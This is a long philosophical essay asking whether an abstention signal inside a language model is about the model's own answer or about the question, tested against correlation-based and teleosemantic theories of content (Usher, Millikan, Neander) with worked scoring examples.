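# When a signal inside a language model is about the model itself: consumer-based theories of content applied to abstention and hedging

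## The question, and why correlation cannot answer it

A theory of content explains what makes an internal state about one thing and not another, such as why a burst of firing in a frog's brain stands for a fly, or why a row of numbers in a computer stands for Paris. Philosophers have argued over such theories since at least the early 1980s, mostly with animals and people in mind. Consumer-based theories hold that what a signal is about depends on how later parts of the system use it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a new kind of case. Some signals inside them seem to concern the model's own processing, such as the chance that the answer it is preparing is wrong, and other parts of the network may respond to such a signal by making the model decline the question or hedge its answer. Is such a signal about the model's own state, or about the question, which happens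 to be hard?

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this shared running total the residual stream. Each layer's attention mechanism also brings in information from earlier positions in the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the state at a position depends only on the text up to that point. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

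A vector with several thousand entries is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. How far an activation points along the arrow is a single number, which can serve as a signal. Researchers look for directions with probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, fitted to recorded activations to predict some property, such as whether the text is in French or whether the model's answer will be wrong. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing the output. If adding more of a "likely wrong" direction makes the model reply that it does not know, something later in the network responds to that direction.

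Suppose a user asks where a minor nineteenth-century painter was born, and the model is about to answer "Lyon". An internal state that stands for the painter's birthplace or obscurity is a first-order representation, because it is about something other than the system's own representations. A state that stands for the unreliability of the answer "Lyon" is a metarepresentation, because its correctness depends on the content of another representation. Its warning is accurate if the painter was born elsewhere and a false alarm otherwise. Obscurity and unreliability usually occur together, and a signal about either could lead the model to abstain.

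The network computes the warning signal from the model's own state, but that is not enough to make the signal about that state. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) quotes a definition by LeCun and colleagues in which deep networks consist of modules that "each transform the representation at one level" into a more abstract one. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects. The later layers have access to the picture only through the earlier layers' activations, yet nobody concludes that a wheel detector is about edge detectors. In a transformer, too, every layer above the first takes earlier layers' output as its input. If reading an activation were enough to make a state about that activation, nearly everything in the network would be a metarepresentation, and calling the warning signal one would not distinguish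 it from most other states.

### The case for correlation

So some further fact has to distinguish the wheel detector from a warning about the model's own answer. Strength of correlation is the natural first candidate, and it is more plausible than critics sometimes allow.

The idea developed in response to problems with a cruder one. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever always causes it. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Since a fox can cause the belief, the theory has to give it the content "a cat or a small fox", which makes her belief true. The same reasoning makes every apparent error true. Fred Dretske's 1981 theory had a related defect. It held that a state R carries information about S only if, given the background conditions,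 P(S | R) = 1, meaning that S is certain once R occurs. Such certainty is rare in nature, and a state that guarantees the presence of its object can never be mistaken.

Marius Usher, a psychologist, replaced certainty with a comparison in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). The measure is the mutual information between a state and a thing, the logarithm of P(R and S) / (P(R) × P(S)), which is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would have it. By Bayes' rule the ratio equals P(R | S) / P(R), and also P(S | R) / P(S). Hold the state fixed and compare the things it might be about: P(R) is the same throughout, so the ranking depends on P(R | S) alone. Hold the thing fixed and compare states, and the ranking depends on P(S | R). This gives two conditions for R to represent S:

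1. S makes R more probable than any other candidate does.
2. R makes S more probable than any other state of the system does.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, illustrate the conditions with dogs. Wolves and fat cats sometimes activate a population of neurons labeled DOG, but dogs activate it more reliably, which satisfies the first condition. A MAMMAL population also responds to dogs, but a dog is more likely to be present when DOG fires than when MAMMAL does, which satisfies the second.

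Error is now easy to accommodate, because a fox can trigger the cat state without becoming part of its content. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats mistakes as a by-product of noisy categorisation in a brain that is working normally. Content also needs no evolutionary history. Usher describes monkeys whose prefrontal neurons responded to cats after one round of training and to long-legged animals after the task changed. A theory that says history fixes content seems to imply that those neurons still mean "cat", which is hard to believe. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, adds that dependence, like the precision of representations, comes in degrees, and that researchers can measure it to discover what a state is about instead of stipulating it.

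The view also fits what scientists do. Since Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, neuroscientists have often identified what a cell represents with the stimulus that gets the strongest response from it. Researchers who use probes on language models do much the same when they name a direction after the property it predicts best. A language model also has no ancestors, which gives a clear advantage to a theory that needs only present correlations. If the view were right, routine measurement would solve the puzzle about the painter. We would check whether the warning signal correlates better with obscure subjects or with unreliable answers, and take the stronger correlate to be what the signal represents.

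### The red moving object

Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that relying on correlation can lead us to mistake a representation of the world for a metarepresentation, or the reverse.

Suppose someone watches a red object move. The visual system processes colour and motion in separate pathways and then combines the results, so there is a colour signal, a motion signal and a combined signal. Any vision scientist would say that the combined signal is about a red moving object. But the object affects the combined signal only through the two earlier signals. When the system mistakes a stationary red object for a moving one, all three signals fire even though no red moving object is in view. The combined signal rarely fires when a red moving object is present but one of the earlier signals is missing. So the two earlier signals together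 predict the combined signal at least as well as the object does. Condition 1 therefore gives no more reason to treat the object as the content than to treat the earlier pair as the content, and where the pair predicts strictly better, it implies that the combined signal is a metarepresentation.

Sebastián and Artiga back this up with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If X affects Z only through Y (a Markov chain, X → Y → Z), then Z cannot carry more information about X than it carries about Y. They print the theorem with a strict "greater than", whereas the correct sign is "greater than or equal to", and the case of equality will matter below. The theorem also concerns averages over all the values that X, Y and Z can take, so it does not by itself rank two particular probabilities. A line of arithmetic does that:

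P(Z | X) = P(Y | X) × P(Z | Y) + P(not Y | X) × P(Z | not Y)

The left side is a weighted average of P(Z | Y) and P(Z | not Y), so it cannot exceed P(Z | Y) as long as Y makes Z more likely. Suppose both early signals fire for 90 per cent of red moving objects, and the combined signal fires 95 per cent of the time when both fire and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. The probability that the combined signal fires is then 0.856 given a red moving object and 0.95 given that both early signals fire.

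Condition 2 might have blocked the result if some other state predicted the early pair better than the combined signal does. No such state exists in a system with only these three signals, and there is probably none where most red things move and most moving things are red.

An earlier version of this example, in Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, compared the object with the motion signal alone. The philosopher Dan Ryder pointed out in a published comment that many moving things are not red, so the motion signal often fires without the combined signal and predicts it badly. Ryder suggested using the conjunction of colour and motion instead, and Sebastián and Artiga adopted the change.

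Rosa Cao, commenting on the same draft, objected that vision is not a single chain. A red surface sets off different early signals in sunlight, shade and lamplight, and these converge on one later signal. It may be that no single early signal tracks the later one as closely as the red surface does. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the disjunction "the sunlight signal or the shade signal or the lamplight signal" predicts the later signal at least as well as the surface does. They hardly need the disjunction under condition 1 as it stands, because the surface's score is an average over the early signals, and at least one of those must equal or beat the average. Cao's objection is stronger against measures like Eliasmith's, which cover all stimulus conditions together, and there the reply does depend on the disjunction.

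A defender might try to exclude such disjunctions as gerrymandered by limiting contents to natural-looking categories. Ryder thinks this is too strict, because people have a concept of furniture, which is not a natural category. But without some such restriction, "square in good light" is a better candidate than "square" for the content of a perception of a square on the informational view. Its defenders would have to assume from the start the categories whose role in thought the view was meant to explain.

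### The argument in reverse

So far this looks like a familiar problem for purely informational theories, which tend to treat a signal as representing its nearest cause inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián raise the same problem about the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces but normally correlates even better with neurons earlier in the visual pathway. The second half of the argument goes in the opposite direction.

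Take a state that represents red things, and a metarepresentation of it, such as the belief that one is seeing something red. Forming the belief may demand more than merely having the perception. Suppose a red thing is present on 60 per cent of the occasions when the perceptual state occurs, and that the belief forms only when that state is strong enough for the figure to reach 80 per cent. The belief is then the better indicator of red things, and by condition 2 it has the stronger claim to be about them. (Sebastián and Artiga attach these two figures to the probability of the state given a red object. The comparison needs them the other way round, as here.)

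Condition 1 is harder to reverse, because the perceptual state is the nearer cause of the belief and would normally predict it better than red things do. So they add a second stimulus, common wherever red things are, that can trigger the belief directly. When a red thing fails to produce the perceptual state, this stimulus may still trigger the belief. Red things, perceptual state and belief then no longer form a Markov chain, so the data processing inequality no longer applies, and the belief can correlate better with red things than with the perception it is supposed to be about.

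Cao replied that this begs the question, and asked what independent reason there is to call a state a metarepresentation if it correlates better with something outside the system than with anything inside it. Sebastián and Artiga answer that whether a person can believe "I am seeing something red" would then depend on which stimuli happen to accompany red things nearby, which is absurd. That seems right for people, since there are other grounds for thinking they have such beliefs. It is much less clear that there are such grounds for a language model, so Cao's question still stands there. The reverse case does show that what correlation implies about the content of a model's signal can change with the surroundings, even when that change has nothing to do with how the signal works.

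### Ruling out internal states

Eliasmith anticipated the first half of the problem. A vehicle (the physical state that carries a content) probably has its highest statistical dependence with another vehicle that feeds it, and a theory that took that other vehicle as the referent would be a kind of solipsism. Eliasmith therefore excludes causes that fall under the computational description, meaning the account of how the system's own neurons work. The referent of a state is the set of remaining causes with the highest statistical dependence on it. Activity in the thalamus drives activity in the visual cortex, but both belong to the computation, so the cortical activity cannot be about the thalamic activity.

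Sebastián and Artiga call the clause ad hoc, which is a little unfair, because Eliasmith gives a reason for it. He argues that a theory of representation describes how a system relates to what it represents, so the rule should apply only to what lies outside the system. But this assumes that a system never represents any part of itself.

They make two further replies. The first draws on the view, held by many philosophers, that computations are operations on representations. If they are right, we must know which states represent what before we can say which ones fall under the computational description, so the clause would presuppose what it is meant to establish. They acknowledge that this account of computation is controversial. The reply is also weak against a transformer, because we can write down everything the network does as arithmetic on its weights without mentioning content.

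Their other reply, the relevant one here, is that the clause excludes metarepresentation by definition. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a person consciously sees red only if some state, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, represents the perception of red. Those theories may well be false, but a definition of "represents" should not refute them. Eliasmith's clause would likewise settle the case of the painter without anyone looking at the model. The warning signal could not be about the answer in preparation, because both are activations in one computation.

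One could also avoid choosing between internal and external content. On Brian Skyrms's theory, a signal's content is a list of how much it raises or lowers the probability of every state of affairs, and Cao suggests that a signal may often have both an internal and an external target. Sebastián and Artiga reply that if the list leaves out internal states, the theory again excludes metarepresentation by definition, and if it includes them, a perception and a belief about that perception may have much the same list. The perception and the belief explain quite different behaviour, so a theory that gives them much the same content misses a useful distinction.

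### The same problem in a network

Sebastián and Artiga write about vision. What follows applies their argument to a transformer, where the mathematics is simpler and the outcome slightly different.

Let x be the prompt, h1 the activations at every position in some early layer, and h2 a later state. Apart from the random choice of output tokens, which then become part of the next input, the network is deterministic: x fixes h1, and h1 fixes h2. The information that h2 carries about the prompt is

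I(x; h2) = H(h2) − H(h2 | x)

where H(h2), the entropy of h2, measures how uncertain h2 is across prompts, and H(h2 | x) measures how much of that uncertainty remains for someone who knows the prompt. None remains, so I(x; h2) = H(h2), an identity that *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) states for deterministic networks in general. The same reasoning holds with h1 in place of x. Hence

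I(x; h2) = I(h1; h2) = H(h2)

The data processing inequality holds with equality, so h2 has the same mutual information with the prompt as with the earlier activations, h1. We therefore cannot tell from correlation across inputs which of the two h2 is about. Usher's conditions don't settle this either. Any prompt that produces a given value of h2 produces it with probability 1, and so does the intermediate h1. The conditions don't allow ties, so under them h2 would be about neither.

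The tie also holds beyond small examples. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in many deterministic networks with discrete inputs, such as text, the mutual information between the input and a layer is the same whatever the weights. For transformers, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. Each layer, taken as a whole, therefore carries all the information about the prompt and about every other layer.

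A single direction carries much less information, which breaks the tie. Here h1 is the reading along one early direction that tracks how unreliable the answer is, and h2 is the later warning signal. The layers in between use much more than h1, so h1 alone will not usually determine h2. When it doesn't, I(h1; h2) falls below H(h2) while I(x; h2) stays the same, so the prompt shares more information with h2 than h1 does. But the prompt shares at least as much information with every signal in the network as any other candidate does, and "the entire prompt" is a useless answer to the question of what a signal is about.

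A defender would sensibly replace the entire prompt with one of its features, such as the obscurity of the subject. That makes the comparison a real one, but its result depends on the test questions. A set with many obscure facts that the model has learned well will distinguish obscurity from unreliability, but not every set will. Carefully chosen questions can reveal the cue, the feature that triggers the signal, but the signal may be about something else. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the dronefly *Eristalis tenax*, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose bees and droneflies each set off a predator's avoidance state 60 per cent of the time, and droneflies make up 60 per cent of the two populations combined. Most occurrences of the state then coincide with droneflies. Yet the predator leaves the insect alone, which makes no sense if the state means "harmless fly".

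Steering can separate x from h1, which correlation cannot do. A researcher can keep the prompt fixed, alter the early activation and see whether the warning signal changes. If it does, the early activation is one of the signal's causes. That was already likely given how the layers connect, and the same experiment on the image classifier would show that edge detectors drive the wheel detector. Interventions can show which earlier states affect a signal and which later parts respond to it, but showing that a state causes a signal does not show that the signal is about that state.

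Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion about the claim that large models converge on shared representations of reality. They argue that finding similar activation patterns in two models does not establish what either pattern is about. They also report a result by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size, which weakens the hope that larger models will make the correlational method more decisive.

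### Would function help?

Sebastián and Artiga think the obvious remedy is to add the notion of function. On the usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a thing's function is the effect for which selection kept things of its kind. A thing keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, so a heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it. A metarepresentation would then be a state whose function is to indicate another representation, while a first-order state's function would be to indicate something else. Evolution might have kept part of the visual cortex for indicating stimuli and part of the prefrontal cortex for indicating the organism's own states, whatever the correlations are.

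Both commentators prefer this to correlation alone. Cao expects functions to target internal states when an organism has to deal with those states, for example to revise them. Two views can make this idea precise: Ruth Millikan's, that a signal is about what its user needs to be true, and Nicholas Shea's, that a signal can represent an error in another signal.

But Sebastián and Artiga doubt that appealing to function is enough to settle what a signal is about. They ask why the combined visual signal should have the function of carrying information about red moving objects rather than about the colour and motion signals that produce it. When the signal helped an animal by coinciding with a red moving object, it normally coincided with those two signals as well. A closer look at the process of selection, or at the mechanism that receives the signal, might decide the matter. They suspect that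 the theory would then no longer need the correlation, a result that Cao is happy to accept. The same doubt applies to the painter. Suppose training rewarded a model for declining whenever its answer would have been wrong, and the model came to do so through a signal that rises for obscure subjects. On the rewarded occasions, the subject was obscure and the answer was unreliable, so the reward alone does not determine whether training kept the signal because it tracked obscurity or because it tracked unreliability.

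## Millikan's view that a signal is about what its user needs to be true

Sebastián and Artiga left open whether examining the mechanism that receives a signal could settle what the signal is about. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had already built a theory around that mechanism in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and condensed it in "Biosemantics" (1989). When a small dark object moves across a frog's visual field, a signal in the visual system makes the tongue shoot out, and the frog gets a meal only if the object is food. So on Millikan's view the signal means that there is food at that spot, even though the frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement and cannot detect nutrition.

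Millikan's theory starts from the question of how a representation can be false. In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* (1991), Millikan notes that a thing can fail to be a true representation either by being false or by not being a representation at all. A pebble doesn't match today's weather, but it isn't a false forecast. Distinguishing these two failures requires an account of function, not just of how true representations relate to the world, because only something with a function can fail to perform it.

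### From function to content

Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a thing need not perform its function often. The eyeblink reflex shuts the eye uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, adds the example of sperm, which very rarely meet an egg, although meeting one is part of any explanation of how sperm perform their function. Millikan calls an explanation of such past successes a Normal explanation, and the circumstances it must mention Normal conditions. The capital N distinguishes "Normal" from what usually happens.

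A representation always stands between a producer and a consumer, two parts that selection or learning has fitted to each other. In the frog, these are the visual system and the mechanism that catches prey. "Biosemantics", in a line that Bergman (2021) quotes in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, advises that the producing side "had better pay undivided attention to the language of its consumer". As a recipe for finding the content of a signal, the theory comes to this:

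1. Identify the signal's producer and its consumer.
2. Find the consumer's function, the effect that led evolution or learning to keep it.
3. Take the past occasions on which it had that effect, and explain its success in as little detail as will do.
4. Pick out the condition in that explanation that goes with this signal in particular. That condition is the content.

The third step limits how much the explanation may include. Artiga says that to explain how hearts circulate blood, we have to mention closed vessels and regular electrical impulses, but not where the impulses come from. The fourth step removes background conditions. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity to catch its food, but these are present whether or not the signal occurs.

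Millikan also requires a mapping rule that pairs each signal in a family with a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to send other beavers diving for cover. The time and place of a slap correspond to the time and place of danger. A honeybee's dance has a richer rule, since the length and direction of the bee's run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Shea (2010), in *Millikan’s Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether these systematic correspondences really help explain anything. They explain little when a signal is only on or off, but the rule will matter below for a different reason.

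The frog is the standard example of a cue that differs from the content, and monkey alarm calls are another example. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), holds that the listeners' response to a call fixes its content, which is the circumstance in which that response would help them survive. The closest parallel to abstention is Artiga's example of red-backed salamanders, which forage much less when the water around them carries certain odours, usually from predators such as garter snakes. Holding back helped their ancestors when a predator was near and otherwise meant missing out on food or a mate. The cue is a smell, and the internal signal means that a predator is nearby.

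### The abstention gate

Suppose a model answers test questions for points. It scores +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above 2/3. Every 100 questions divide as follows.

| Subject | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered | Average score for answering |
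|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 40 | 10 | 30 | −1.25 |
| Familiar | 60 | 45 | 15 | +0.25 |

A model that always answers scores 55 − 90 = −35. Suppose it acquires a gate in which some layers produce a signal when the subject is obscure, and later layers respond by replacing the prepared answer with "I don't know". The model now answers only the familiar questions and scores 45 − 30 = +15. A perfect error gate, which stopped every wrong answer and no right one, would bring the score to +55.

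Assume for now that training kept the gate because it raised the score, and that training can give parts functions as natural selection does. The producer is the set of layers that raise the signal, and the consumer is the set that withholds the answer. The consumer's function is to save points that answering would lose. It did so 30 of the 40 times the gate fired, saving 60 points. The other ten times it withheld a right answer, losing 10 points in total. The least detailed explanation of the 30 successes is that the answer would have been wrong and that wrong answers lose two points. The penalty is the same whether or not the gate fires, so it is a background condition, which leaves "this answer is wrong" as the signal's content.

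But the subject was obscure on all 30 occasions too, so the doubt that Sebastián and Artiga raised about function applies here. Millikan's theory has an answer, which Artiga spells out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. When we look for the content, we hold the presence of the signal fixed and ask what else explains the consumer's success. We exclude any cause that mattered only because it produced the signal. Once the gate has fired, obscurity does nothing more to explain the consumer's success. Whether the subject is obscure or familiar, abstaining gains two points if the model would have got the question wrong and loses one if it would have got it right.

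We could not have learned this from the scores alone. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature with a brain mechanism that goes on near orange round things, most of which are peaches, and makes the creature eat them. The mechanism contributes the same amount to fitness whether we count it as detecting peaches or orange round things, because the creature eats the same things either way. The same problem arises for the gate. Compared with always answering, it has 30 hits worth +2 each and 10 false alarms worth −1 each if we count it as an error detector, or 40 hits worth +1.25 on average and no false alarms if we count it as an obscurity detector. Both total +50. Millikan's recipe gives a single answer only because it depends on what explained the successes, and much of the later dispute is about how much an appeal to explanation can settle.

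The signal also doesn't have to be right most of the time. A firing gains two points if the answer was wrong and loses one if it was right, so a gate raises the score as long as more than a third of its firings catch errors. On an easier test, where the model would get only 20 questions in 100 wrong, a gate that fired 30 times and caught 12 errors would gain 24 points and lose 18. Its signal would still mean "this answer is wrong", even though it would be false in 60 per cent of its firings.

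This tolerance has a limit. On the original test, a gate that fired on 40 questions at random would stop about 18 wrong answers and 22 right ones, for a net gain of 14 points, because answering everything is such a poor policy. Its successes have the same explanation as before, but a random signal surely does not mean that the answer is wrong. So the consumer's needs alone cannot determine what a signal means. In Artiga's formal statement of the theory, the producer must also have the function of making the signal when the condition holds, and a random generator has no such function. Shea turns a requirement of this kind into a separate input condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Millikan rejects the common description of her theory as one in which the consumer alone fixes content.

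### Whether a wrong answer is a fact about the model

The warning "This answer is wrong" is about both the model's answer and the world. Whether "Lyon" is wrong depends on where the painter was born, so a complete record of the model's activations would not establish it. The warning is still a metarepresentation because whether it is correct also depends on what the model is about to answer. If the painter was born in Dijon, the warning is correct when the model is about to answer "Lyon" and incorrect when it is about to answer "Dijon".

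However, a first-order content competes with it. "The painter was not born in Lyon" is true in exactly the same circumstances and mentions no answer. The place and time of a beaver's slap are part of the signal, and we could likewise treat the prepared answer as part of a compound signal in which the gate acts as the word "not". The compound signal would then be about the painter, because "not p" is about whatever p is about.

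Millikan's 1984 book gives some support to the other reading, that the signal is about the prepared answer, because a Normal explanation should cite conditions that were uniform over as many past cases as possible. The prepared answer was false in all 30 successes, while the painter's not having been born in Lyon is relevant to at most one. But a rule that maps the signal to the negation of whatever answer was prepared is also uniform, so this isn't decisive. A gate that only abstains doesn't favour either reading, but a further use of the signal could. If later layers also excluded Lyon when reasoning about the painter's life, that would favour the negation. If they gave less weight to whatever part of the network had supplied "Lyon", that would favour a report on the answer.

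A third candidate is "the chance of being right here is below two in three", which is about the model's reliability rather than the truth of one answer. If the signal means this, the ten lost points were bad luck, because abstaining was the right bet on every obscure question. Training does reward what works on average, which supports this reading. But Millikan's explanation depends on the occasions when the consumer succeeded, and a low chance of being right saved no points when the answer happened to be right. Similarly, the beaver's slap means danger, not probable danger, although beavers often dive when there is none. The chance also depends on how we group the questions. The same question may belong to one group that the model gets right 25 per cent of the time (obscure subjects) and another that it gets right 70 per cent of the time (birthplaces of painters), and the recipe gives no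 way to choose between them.

### A filter outside the model

The gate could instead sit outside the network, as a short program that an engineer writes to look up how common the words in a question are and block the model's answer when they are rare. The program fires on the same 40 questions and produces the same score of +15. If the engineer keeps it because of that score, the recipe gives its signal the same content as before, that the model's answer is wrong.

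In principle, it makes no difference that the program is an artefact. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes how a screwdriver gets a function from the intentions of the person who uses it. The content of the program's signal would then depend on the intentions of the engineer who installed it. If another engineer installed the same program to protect the privacy of little-known people, neither its successes nor its signal would have anything to do with wrong answers.

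The filter can plausibly be said to represent the model's error. Millikan means the theory to cover signals between animals, as well as maps and sentences, so a signal in one system can be about another. But the content "this answer is wrong" is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because a program that never reads the model's activations can produce a signal with that content. It can even do so before the model has prepared any answer, in which case "this answer" must mean the one the model is going to give.

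The obscurity gate may track the model's own processing no better than the filter does. Suppose we steer the model's prepared answer from "Lyon" to the correct "Dijon" without changing the question. The filter's signal would stay the same, and so would the signal of a gate that responds only to obscurity. The signal of a gate that responds to the prepared answer would change. That difference matters to whether a model keeps track of its own processing, yet Millikan's recipe gives all three signals the same content.

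### The command to abstain

Millikan thinks that simple signals usually describe and direct at once, so a signal that makes a model abstain may also describe something. When a hen finds food it calls, and the chicks come and eat. The call is directive because its function is to get the chicks to do this. It is also descriptive because it does its job only if there is food where the hen is. Its directive content is "come here and eat", and its descriptive content is "here's food". Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and holds that they are more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive ones. The chicks can act on the call without inference, whereas a purely descriptive state, such as the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, leads to action only through an inference that combines it with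 a desire, such as the desire to stay dry.

The gate fits this account well. Its signal directly makes the model withhold the answer, so it means both "this answer is wrong" and "abstain". A critic could object that it means only "abstain", since every useful command has conditions under which obeying it helps, and those conditions are not part of what it commands. Millikan would agree that they are not part of the directive content, but would count them as a second content.

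Artiga argues that the theory may leave no purely descriptive representations, not even beliefs. On the standard version, every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect. If a signal commands the effect it is supposed to make its consumer produce, then every representation commands something. Artiga leaves open whether to give up the dual account or revise the rest of the theory. The label "descriptive and directive" is therefore weak evidence of anything about the gate, since the theory may have to apply it to every signal.

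Changing the scoring would be more informative. With a penalty of c for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining when p is above c/(1 + c). Lowering the penalty from 2 to 0.2 reduces this threshold to one in six. The 40 obscure questions, which the model has a one in four chance of getting right, then become worth answering (10 − 6 = +4 points). If the signal is tied to abstention, the model will have to suppress it or lose those points. If other parts of the network combine the signal with information about the penalty, they can keep using it and change only the response. In the second case, there is good reason to separate "this answer is wrong" from "abstain".

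### Obscurity again

The most general objection to Millikan is that the history of selection does not single out one content. In Jerry Fodor's 1990 version, the flies in a frog's surroundings are the only small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies was then just as good for the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe selection as having favoured either.

Artiga divides the problem into horizontal and vertical indeterminacy. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns which cause in the chain leading to the signal it represents, such as the mosquito, the light from it or the pattern on the dragonfly's retina. Millikan's recipe resolves this, because only the mosquito fed the dragonfly. In the gate's case, it likewise excludes rare words and early activations. Vertical indeterminacy concerns which of a single thing's properties the signal represents. The mosquito was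 nutritious, small and free of poison, all of which helped the dragonfly, and Artiga doubts that even the least detailed explanation can single out one of them.

The gate also has a vertical problem. Scores come from an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. When the key is mistaken, abstaining from a true answer can save two points. Strictly, then, the successes depended on the key marking the answer wrong. There is also always the catch-all content "abstaining will raise the score". Papineau's later work restricts content to what the consumer achieves without help from other systems, which would favour "wrong" over "bad for the score". Bergman objects that this restriction doesn't go far enough in the frog's case, because the frog has no other system for making sure that its insects are not poisonous.

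Karen Neander, a philosopher who gave the producer the main role, would say that the gate's signal means "obscure question". On her theory, a perceptual signal represents what the producing system has the function of responding to, and a system can only have been selected for a sensitivity it had. Frogs' eyes respond to small, dark, moving things rather than to nutrition. The gate responds to obscure subjects rather than to errors, so on this theory it made no mistake when it fired on the ten obscure questions the model would have got right.

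A story by Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this attractive. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that they enjoy and that red things cause. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see something red, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf here. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and will walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. The corresponding test for the gate would be a case where it fires on an obscure subject even though the model happens to know that subject thoroughly.

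Millikan accepts the result about the kimu and distinguishes the property that a signal represents from the property that causes it. Without this distinction, Millikan argues, a tortoise could never think of something as food, because being nutritious is invisible. Neander's view also has trouble because light on the retina is an even more immediate cause of the frog's signal than the speck is. Neander answers that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round, but Bergman notes that many critics think this answer fails.

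Neander adds that it is odd to say that a frog is in error when its visual system is working as it should. This point is weaker here than it first seems, because Neander allows that people often misrepresent without any malfunction, since they acquire their capacities by learning and inference, and a language model also gets its gate by a kind of learning. Neander also limits her theory to sensory and perceptual representations, and it is far from clear that a signal in the middle of a language model counts as either.

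### How much the producer must detect

Neander and Millikan disagreed most sharply over hoverflies. A male hoverfly darts after a passing shadow that, often enough, belongs to a female. Neander objected that the chase leaves descendants only if the female is fertile and survives to lay eggs, so Millikan's theory would make all of that part of the signal's content. Millikan replied that a signal's producer can have the function of signalling a condition only if it is sensitive to natural signs of that condition, and the male encounters no sign of fertility. A female whose shadow he sees is no more likely to be fertile than any other female.

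That test can also be applied to the gate. Answers to obscure questions are wrong 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the gate fires. The reasoning that excludes fertility from the content of the hoverfly's signal therefore also excludes error from the content of the gate's, leaving only "obscure question". But the same reasoning would exclude food from the content of the frog's signal, because the small dark specks that set it off are no likelier to be food than other small dark specks. Millikan certainly wants that content to include food.

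Martínez argues that the test depends on which cases are compared. Among all hoverflies, the shadow raises the chance of a fertile female, and for a reason. Among all questions, the gate's firing raises the chance of an error from 45 to 75 per cent. If that is enough, the gate's content again includes error, and the hoverfly's again includes fertility. It is hard to find a principled reason to include one and not the other. A gate that separated wrong answers from right ones among equally obscure questions would pass the test on either comparison, and researchers can measure whether signals in real models separate answers in this way.

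Martínez's own solution is that the signal refers to the kind of thing that keeps the cue and the benefit together. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious, and their reproduction keeps these properties together, so the signal means "peach". In the gate's case, obscurity and error presumably go together because the model saw little text about obscure subjects in training. The signal would then mean something like "a subject that this model has learned little about". This content concerns the model, but not the answer it is preparing. Martínez does not discuss such cases, and it is doubtful that thinly covered subjects form a natural kind as peaches do.

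Bergman would rather accept the indeterminacy. Words such as "bald" mean something even though they have no sharp boundary, and a frog's signal may likewise have content even if no fact settles whether it means "speck", "fly" or "food". Bergman points out that the philosophers who dispute the case cannot even agree on which answer a good theory should give, and thinks the best explanation is that there is no right answer. Bergman does not expect the same problem with human beliefs, because people draw inferences from one belief to another, and those inferences help fix what the beliefs are about.

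This position is reasonable for frogs, but it has more serious consequences for the gate. "Speck" and "food" are both first-order contents, so it makes little difference if the frog's signal is indeterminate between them. But "obscure question" is a first-order content, while "this answer is wrong" is metarepresentational. If the gate's signal is indeterminate between those two, there is no fact as to whether it is about the model's own answer. Bergman's remark about inference suggests that there would be such a fact if the signal had several uses and combined with other signals, so that reading it as "obscure" would leave some of those uses unexplained.

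### Content for almost anything

Another objection is that the theory ascribes content to too many things. Vision scientists call some cells in the visual cortex edge detectors, and Papineau asks whether there really are such representations beyond public language and everyday psychology. Tyler Burge argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that we should ascribe representations only where doing so explains something that a plainer description leaves out. Theories like Millikan's ascribe them to plants and bacteria, and arguably to everything alive. Some bacteria swim along magnetic field lines and so reach water with little oxygen, and a description of the magnets inside them seems enough to explain this.

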